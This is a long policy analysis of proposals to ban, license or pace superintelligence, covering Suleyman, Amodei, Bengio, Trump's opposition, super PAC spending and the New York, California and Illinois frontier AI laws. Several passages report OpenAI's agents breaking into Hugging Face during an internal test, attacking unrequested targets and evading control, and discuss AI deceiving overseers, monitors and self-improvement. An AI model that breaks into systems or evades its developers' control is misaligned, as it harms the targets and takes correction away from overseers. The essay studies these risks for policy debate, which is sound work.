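Microsoft comes closest to describing its goal in the campaigners' terms. Until 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). This size limit was in effect a private version of Aguirre's cap on computation. Suleyman called it "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. After the two companies renegotiated, he announced a superintelligence team on 6 November 2025.

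In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published the same day, Suleyman (2025) says the team would build humanist superintelligence, which he describes as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. It would concentrate on particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have "real restrictions on autonomy". He thinks this approach could deliver "almost all the benefits of AI" without the most extreme risks. This is very nearly the Future of Life Institute's case for tool AI. In a version for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he adds that such AI must forever remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

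Suleyman wants limits because he thinks developers would have to both contain a self-improving superintelligence (secure and control it) and align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them). Since the system would keep changing, they would have to do both forever, as would every start-up and government that had one. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee this. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Tegmark had called the race to AGI a suicide race a year earlier.

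His answer is to build a series of narrower systems, which he expects to be easier to contain and align. The main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program for medical diagnosis. On case challenges from the New England Journal of Medicine, it found the right diagnosis 85% of the time, while doctors managed about 20% at most. The doctors worked without reference books or colleagues, so the gap in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

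MAI-DxO has a narrow purpose, medical diagnosis, but it works by coordinating general-purpose language models, including OpenAI's. A law could allow the diagnostic program and still prevent the development of better models for it to use. Campaigners who say they would keep the benefits of medical AI face the same problem whenever a medical product depends on a frontier model.

Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion for everyone who wants one, is not narrow, because an assistant that can help with anything in a person's life needs general abilities and probably a good deal of autonomy. He wants the companion to help people learn, get things done and make them feel supported, and he says it should support human relationships rather than replace them. Aguirre, however, counts the race to build companions among four races that endanger people.

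The essay also leaves the limits vague. Suleyman names no maximum amount of computation, no ability that Microsoft will refuse to build and no outside body to check compliance. A system that only "tends" towards a specific domain could become quite general before anyone could accuse the company of breaking its commitment.

### Suleyman's signature

The declaration's website lists Suleyman among its four most prominent signers, along with Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. His signature is surprising because the Future of Life Institute deliberately kept the industry out of the meeting that ratified the text. Suleyman does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed.

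Suleyman's definition of superintelligence may explain this. In the November 2025 essay he defines it as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. A program that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor would not qualify, despite the name Microsoft gives it. Someone could therefore run Microsoft's team and honestly support a prohibition on superintelligence, if the team builds only specialised systems. The declaration would also forbid AI that improves itself autonomously, and Suleyman has called AI improving AI a dangerous capability.

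The signature is harder to reconcile with how Microsoft competes. Suleyman told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025) that the company planned to build safer, more human-centred frontier models, and frontier models are general by nature. Abhijith (2026) noted in *Really, really nervous* that Microsoft was still racing to the frontier and was adding AI agents to Windows 11.

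He has also kept the decision about safety inside the company. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence*). A year later he said that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) reported. Under either promise, Microsoft's engineers could decide that a system was safe and carry on, whereas the declaration would require them to wait until scientists broadly agreed and the public approved.

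The two positions are compatible on a narrow reading, but Suleyman signed something stricter than anything he has promised on Microsoft's behalf. His commitment would be tested if the company had a chance to train a general model that outperformed everyone. He signed personally, which commits him only to the spirit of the principles and would not stop Microsoft from training the model.

### The turn to pacing

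The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all employees of companies building frontier models. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) counted 1,273 two days later, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Senior executives signed alongside researchers.

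The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so OpenAI could endorse it as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

That point came within seven weeks, at least in the companies' public statements. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and OpenAI's runaway agents, which had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

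He proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working in their offices. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

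Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Isaac (2026) also named Musk and Hassabis as supporters in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) added Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but did not list Zuckerberg. Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the laboratories to coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

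The companies give up very little by making these endorsements. Each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. A post on social media doesn't change this incentive, but a law could, which is presumably why Amodei took his proposals to Congress on 30 November.

He also announced some steps that do require sacrifices from Anthropic. It has delayed training its next model from November until at least January to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

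In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

### Amodei's plan and a tool-only policy

The table compares Amodei's November plan with Aguirre's scheme, except that the entry on self-improvement comes from the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

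| Issue | Amodei's plan | Tool-only policy |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Legal if it passes tests | Illegal without guarantees of control |
| Superintelligence | Legal if safety keeps up with capability | Illegal |
| Computation | No cap among the five principles | A cap, at first of 10^27 operations |
| AI improving AI | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help | No autonomous self-improvement |
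| Government's role | Can block training or release if the risk is unacceptable | Must license the most capable systems before development |
| Liability | For failing to take reasonable care | Regardless of fault, for systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent |
| China | Export controls, with coordination where possible | Each country bans superintelligence, then both sign a verified agreement |

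The plan's fifth principle, which Parekh summarises, comes closest to a ban. Once a model passed certain capability thresholds, the law would block its training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match. If regulators set a threshold at AI that equals top experts and decided that nobody could yet control such a system, the principle would work much like a ban on AGI. It would have little effect if they accepted a company's assurances. Aguirre's cap on computation is cruder, but a regulator can measure computation without judging whether a safety argument is sound.

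Amodei and the campaigners agree that self-improvement would be dangerous in the extreme case, where a company lets AI build its successor, and that successor the next one, without human intervention or understanding. But for years AI has helped engineers with routine work such as filtering data, and Amodei wants the line for the waiting period to fall somewhere between the two.

That wait would probably fall well short of his target. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working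 with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. These are forecasts about something that has never happened, and Lifland's similar estimates don't independently confirm them because they come from the same group's modelling. Still, the reasoning about the older model seems right. The regulator could extend the wait, and the thresholds could add further delay.

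Liability is an important but much less discussed difference between Amodei and Aguirre. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm they cause "when they fail to exercise reasonable care" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If a company followed every rule but its autonomous agent still escaped and wrecked a hospital's computers, the company might owe nothing under Amodei's standard but would owe the full cost under Aguirre's. Amodei does insist that obeying a federal AI law should not by itself protect a company from lawsuits.

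Amodei also wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A state might then be able to pass its own tool-only law, although he is not encouraging one.

### Why the developers won't stop

The leading developers most often argue that if they stopped, somebody else would carry on. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem, in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster than safer ones. This is a good reason for one company not to stop alone, but it is also a reason to want a legal ban, which would bind every American developer at once.

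Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Parekh reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Tegmark replies that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control, so China has its own reasons to stop. Lifland, who wants a pause in AI research rather than a tool-only policy, accepts that China could catch up during a long slowdown. He would still have the United States pause, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his proposal, if China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

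Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" by making the right choices. An authoritarian government with the most powerful AI is the greater danger only if he is right, because otherwise that AI would be about as dangerous whoever built it first.

The developers also point to the benefits that people would lose. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he has a personal reason to care, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Campaigners reply that specialised tools can provide most of the benefits, and they now have some support from Suleyman.

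The evidence doesn't settle how much patients would lose under a tool-only policy. AlphaFold and MAI-DxO show that AI can excel at a narrow job, such as predicting a protein's shape or diagnosing a disease, but neither runs a research programme. In his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that he had in mind AI that would perform and direct nearly everything biologists do, rather than a tool for analysing data. Patients would lose little if medicine mostly needs better predictions, but the loss could be very large, especially for those who are already ill, if it needs millions of tireless AI researchers that can plan their own experiments.

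A third argument is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

That is a fair criticism of the 2023 letter, but it also seems to be a reason to pause now. If researchers can learn so much from today's models, they could keep studying them while nobody trained anything stronger. Amodei could answer that some dangerous behaviour will appear only in stronger models, as deception did after 2023. In that case, studying current models would never be enough, and developers would have to build each dangerous system to find out how to make it safe. A campaigner would call that a reason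 not to build it. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help.

### AI that answers but does not act

Suleyman wants to make powerful AI safer by limiting the subjects it covers, while Yoshua Bengio would remove its ability to pursue goals. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal-based nonprofit, with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute. Its main project, "Scientist AI", would explain the world and answer questions without having goals or taking actions.

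Bengio's design would use one part to propose theories that could explain the data and another to answer questions using those theories. Both would give probabilities instead of a single confident answer, so users could see when the evidence supported several explanations. A chatbot, by contrast, learns to imitate people and then to please them, and Bengio fears that this may give it human goals, such as self-preservation.

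Scientist AI could also guard other systems. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that chance was too high. Scientist AI would have no reason to help the agent escape, because it would have no goals of its own. But it would have to foresee consequences at least as well as the agent, so Bengio's safe system would need to be extremely capable.

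The old objection to tool AI, which Karnofsky was already answering in 2012, also applies to Scientist AI. Someone could keep asking it for the best next step towards a goal and feed each answer to a program that carried it out. The combination would be an agent, even if neither part was an agent alone. Laws or access controls could discourage this, but the design can't prevent it once other people have a copy.

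Scientist AI still seems to be a research programme rather than a product that could compete with the leading models. LawZero started with a smaller budget than the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025. If Scientist AI succeeded, Aguirre's scheme would treat it leniently because it is passive, as long as it stayed under the cap on computation, but the Sanders-Casar bill would ban it once it outperformed people in most fields.

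## Opposition from accelerationists, the tech industry and the White House

Amodei's plan would let companies build superintelligence once they could show it was safe, but the White House and some of the industry's richest investors oppose even that plan. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that President Trump has been an AI accelerationist from the start. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and think restrictions do more harm than good.

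Some opponents of a ban do not oppose regulation. The table includes David Sacks, who was Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. It also includes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Opponent | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Voluntary promises, and government action against particular models | "Robust regulation" |
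| David Sacks | Product liability, and a voluntary agreement not to build superintelligence | Government approval of models |
| Leading the Future | One light national rulebook | Separate state AI laws |
| Dean Ball | Liability now and safety standards later | A ban, or licensing before anyone has experience with the technology |

Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the Statement on Superintelligence, has made the most careful case against a ban. He debated Tegmark on a podcast in late 2025, and Shapira published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

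### The race with China

Trump's main objection is that any limit on AI would help China. On 14 September 2026 he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). Ball makes a milder version of the argument. He thinks the United States would suffer badly if it deliberately slowed down while other countries did not, but losing to China is not his greatest fear.

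Tegmark replied by distinguishing a suicide race from the race for economic, technological and military dominance. He said a country wins the race for dominance by building powerful tools that it can control. He is confident that Xi Jinping would never let a Chinese company release a superintelligence that nobody could control, because the Communist Party would lose power too. He cited Elon Musk's account of telling senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country. Tegmark said China introduced its first AI regulations within a month.

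This evidence is weak because the story is second-hand and a government can regulate chatbots while still wanting superintelligence. Tegmark's argument also depends on what Chinese leaders believe. If they think their engineers can control a superintelligence, they have strong reason to keep working on one while American companies wait. The objection is therefore strong against a ban that binds only the United States, but much weaker against a verified treaty.

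Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that runs a podcast, that Trump might be the most dovish president on China for quite some time. Ball's remark inadvertently gives supporters of a treaty a reason to hurry.

### What the law would forbid

When the statement came out, Ball called it counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", as thezvi reported. In the debate, he explained his objection by imagining a future model, GPT-7, that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and squeezed a century of scientific progress into a decade. It would be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and would speed up AI research. Ball expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would be dangerous, but a ban on superintelligence would cover it under many plausible definitions of the term.

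The Sanders-Casar bill, written almost a year later, supports his point, because its sponsors' first definition could have covered models already on sale.

Tegmark answered that a law need not define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show independent experts that the risk was small enough. He defended the statement's vagueness as deliberate, saying that laws against child pornography began with broad agreement on some kind of ban and that experts worked out the definitions afterwards.

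Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and said in closing that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. The criticism was fair, because the statement requires broad scientific consensus and public support, while Tegmark's proposed law would let a company go ahead once it had satisfied one panel of experts.

Ball also doubted that a regulator could run such a system. Aircraft makers show that each part meets a standard, such as the right chemistry for turbine blades, and do not have to prove that an aeroplane will never crash. He asked what the equivalent would be for a model that can do almost anything. Tegmark thought the government should ask only for an overall number, such as the average hours of flight before a failure, and let companies decide how to achieve it.

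Engineers can estimate that number for a jet engine because they have tested many engines, but they have no such record for superintelligence. Tegmark and three MIT students tried to calculate how often one popular method of control would fail, and he said it would fail 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. If that is roughly right, no company could meet his standard for years, and the licensing system would in effect be a ban. Ball prefers to set standards after gaining experience, which would avoid this problem only if people survived the early mistakes.

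### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Opponents also fear whoever would enforce a ban. Trump, for example, attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the technology magazine Mindplex, called the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous.

Ball thinks a ban could be dangerous because it would create a monopoly. He argues that researchers can't discover whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one, and that under a ban only a specially approved group could do that work, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". His worst fear is tyranny, which he described as a society in which a few people control a tool of violence, a middle class lives off its legal privileges and a large underclass has little power over anything. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, would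 make tyranny more likely.

Campaigners fear the same concentration of power but expect it to come from AGI. Tegmark said that Sanders and Bannon both dread a future in which everyone depends on handouts from a small group in San Francisco. Neither side has shown that its own approach avoids the danger, since a government could abuse its power to license AI and a company could abuse its control of the only superintelligence.

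Aguirre's chip locks might let governments enforce a cap without monitoring ordinary computer users. That seems realistic for today's largest training runs, which need enormous data centres. But each time governments tightened the cap to keep up with more efficient training, they would have to inspect more and smaller computers, so a permanent ban that was tolerable at first might become quite intrusive later. The objection is strongest here, and chip locks do not fully answer it.

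### Cures and growth

Ball thinks regulators would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities", and cites medicine as an example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests drugs on large groups of patients because its rules date from a time when doctors thought of each disease as a single condition. Cancers differ from person to person and may need individual treatments, which are hard to test on large groups. The system is hard to change because many organisations now depend on it for income. Ball expects an AI regulator to lock in today's assumptions in the same way.

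He also expects existing industries and professions to use the regulator to block competition. If the Supreme Court voted only on whether a new model would take over the world, he said, all nine justices would let it through. A panel of union representatives and other interested groups might reject the same model because it would put people out of work. Tegmark agreed that this could happen and suggested starting with a single requirement, that companies make a good numerical case that a model will not overthrow the government. Many of Tegmark's allies want much more. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, for example, asks for democratic support before AI transforms work, so Ball's prediction is quite plausible.

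Tegmark replied with the campaigners' usual argument for tool AI, and added the example of self-driving cars, which he thinks could soon save more than a million lives a year. He would rather have superintelligence safely in 20 years than unsafely in three.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the danger, and Ball's and Tegmark's estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. If losing control would kill all 8 billion people alive and a ban would remove the whole risk, then on Ball's estimate the ban would save 800,000 lives on average. Cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year, so if only superintelligence could cure it, delaying the cure by about a month would cancel that gain. On Tegmark's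 estimate, the ban would be worth a delay of centuries. At a 1% risk, it would be worth a delay of up to about eight years.

Ball gave two reasons for his low figure. He argued that societies adapt, and that anyone shown today's AI five years earlier would have wrongly predicted the end of elections and of software engineering as a job. He also had a "sneaking suspicion" that no leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that a company might not know what its model could do. An incident in July 2026 supports Tegmark on this point, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had decided to release the model.

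### Liability instead of approval

Sacks thinks the law and the market already discipline AI companies. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September, he told them to slow down without asking for anything in return. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could form a cartel, and to create an approval process that would override product liability. He also said fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

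Aguirre also starts with liability, so Sacks and the campaigners share some ground, but they disagree about whether liability is enough. An agreement between two companies wouldn't bind Meta or anyone in China, and a lawsuit comes only after the damage. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball, who generally prefers courts to regulators, accepts the point about lawsuits. He said that if someone used a model to start a pandemic that cost $100 trillion, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover only a little of what they had lost.

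For such extreme risks, Ball would regulate the physical steps a criminal must take, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. This could stop someone from using a chatbot to make a virus, but it would do much less against an AI that acts by itself on the internet, which is the main risk that a tool-only policy is meant to address.

### The charge of regulatory capture

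On 30 November, the day Amodei's legislative plan came out, Sacks criticised it as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. He argued that mandatory assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell only one family of models. He also complained that such rules cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

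Compliance costs favour large companies in many industries, so the worry is reasonable. But Congress could exempt small models by setting a threshold. The Sanders-Casar pause and the Hawley-Blumenthal tests both apply only above amounts of computation that few companies can afford. A custom model built on a very large one might still be covered, and Congress would have to decide who was responsible for it. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter, so exempting them would carry some risk.

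In September Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This contradicts Sacks's explanation of the companies' motives, since rules can't both ruin the largest companies and protect them from competition. Trump's question would make more sense as a reason to believe the executives, because people rarely ask the government to damage their own businesses for no reason.

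Some critics share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Karpf wants regulation but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

The regulatory capture argument is weakest against a tool-only policy. A ban on AGI would forbid the product that the leading companies are spending most of their money to build, and the campaigners ratified their declaration at a meeting that excluded those companies. Capture is a more serious danger for the licensing that Aguirre wants for systems below the ban's threshold, because officials would judge individual models and the largest companies would have the most lawyers to argue with them.

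### What the White House has said and done

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Ball helped write that year, did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Tegmark praised the omission as a sign of interest in tools. Ball said the many people who wrote the plan could not be sure they meant the same thing by those terms.

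Trump's language became much stronger after the industry's own warnings in September 2026. On the 14th, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles that day and told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu connects these remarks to a view already spreading among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. Sacks, for example, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

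Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In the same speech, Roll Call reported, he said he would use "superintelligence" for AI in general, because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the new name catches on, it will cause trouble for campaigners, because voters could easily think that a ban on superintelligence would forbid ChatGPT.

A week later, on 29 September, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House that in effect left them to police themselves. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its joint head. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (Associated Press, 2026) reports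 that the other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that the group will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. Trump said its purpose was to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans, but he did not mention any power to test or stop a model.

Trump softened slightly in November. Early that month, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on the 19th he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or very light, and together they rule out a ban.

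The Trump administration does restrict AI in particular cases. Trump boasted that it had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, and it temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. So the White House seems to object less to government power over AI than to standing rules that would bind it as well as the companies. A developer that fears arbitrary treatment might come to prefer a clear law.

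### Preemption

Congress has not passed any of the main safety bills, so the American rules for frontier developers come from the states. Preemption would let federal law override those rules. Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot follow fifty different rulebooks. A provision in a 2025 budget bill was meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the industry still needs Congress to pass preemption.

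The effect of preemption on a tool-only policy depends on the federal rules that accompany it. If Congress replaced state laws with light disclosure requirements, no state could ban AGI, even if its voters wanted to. Campaigners for a ban would welcome a single national rulebook if it banned AGI. The dispute in Congress over the FRONTIER Act is about how much authority to leave the states, and Leading the Future wants to leave them very little.

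### Super PACs in the midterms

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main opponent is Public First, which also supports candidates in both parties. The table's figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
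| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic |
| Largest fight | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and more than a quarter of that went on Bores's race. Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of a law it disliked but did not gain an ally. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His defeat may still discourage other state legislators from backing similar laws.

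The networks were more careful in the autumn, when a bipartisan backlash was making them change tactics, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. It adds that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

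Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race in November was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money, about $10 million in total, went to safe seats, so its overall win rate would mean little. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups collect easy victories the same way, and that their largest network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

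The best available record for close races combines the crypto and AI industries. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning, and the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto. The $250 million total also seems to include Public First's spending, so the count doesn't isolate the opponents of regulation, and neither AI network has a clear record of its own.

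Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Voters were also angry about data centres, a more local issue than superintelligence, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits that anger with helping Democrats win. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, which it could use to put pressure on a few more legislators before the next campaign.

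## What governments have adopted

No country seems to have banned AGI or superintelligence. Some governments have instead set mandatory standards for the companies that might build them, mostly requiring them to publish safety plans and report accidents. Xi Jinping and other leaders have said publicly that AI must stay under human control. These statements match the campaigners' central demand, but they don't commit anyone to a particular rule.

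Three of the main laws are American. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three as using the same core template. They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

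The fourth is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. An amendment in July postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

| Demand | Closest provision in the four laws | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence | None | Companies may build it |
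| Stop a model that is too dangerous | The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market | Covers sale in Europe, not development abroad |
| Keep models from escaping control | The state laws treat "evading the control" of a developer or user as a catastrophic risk | Developers must plan for it and report some incidents |
| Limit self-improvement | The state laws cover risks from models that companies use internally | Developers must describe their precautions, with no limit |
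| Off-switch | The AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems | Postponed, and depends on what the system is used for |
| Human oversight | The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems | The same |
| Review before development | New York and Illinois require a disclosure statement | Identifies the company, but does not assess the model |

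### When a model escapes

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Their most extensive duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if it involves the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". California's law also lists evading control, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

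Loss of control, the campaigners' main fear, is therefore a legal category in three states. In New York, it gives a large developer several duties:

- It must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them, including the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight.
- It must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months.
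- It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports.

The imaginary agent described earlier takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which is well over the threshold. Before releasing it, its developer would have to describe the precautions it had taken and publish a summary of the risks, and could then sell the agent. The same rules would apply to a passive version, because the laws don't distinguish between models that act and models that only answer.

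New York's law would cover some new models that the Kill Switch Act would not, because it counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates, not just what the technology earned. But a well-funded start-up that hadn't sold anything could train a superintelligence without having to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to report critical incidents.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

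The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this leaves out. There are no reports that OpenAI's agents injured anyone, so the incident would qualify only under the clause on deception. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this clause doesn't apply either, because the incident happened during an evaluation or didn't make a catastrophe much more likely. The 72-hour clock also starts only when a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the break-in.

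New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their freedom of information laws, so people outside government would learn little about incidents even if companies reported every one. New York will publish anonymised, combined information once a year from 2028, but a voter probably couldn't use it to find out whether one company had repeatedly lost control of its models. The law firm Akerman describes the Illinois approach as requiring transparency and then leaving the public to judge, on the principle of "buyer beware". That is true of the published frameworks but not of incident reports.

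Illinois goes further than the other states by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. A company that commits to very little in its framework could therefore pass easily.

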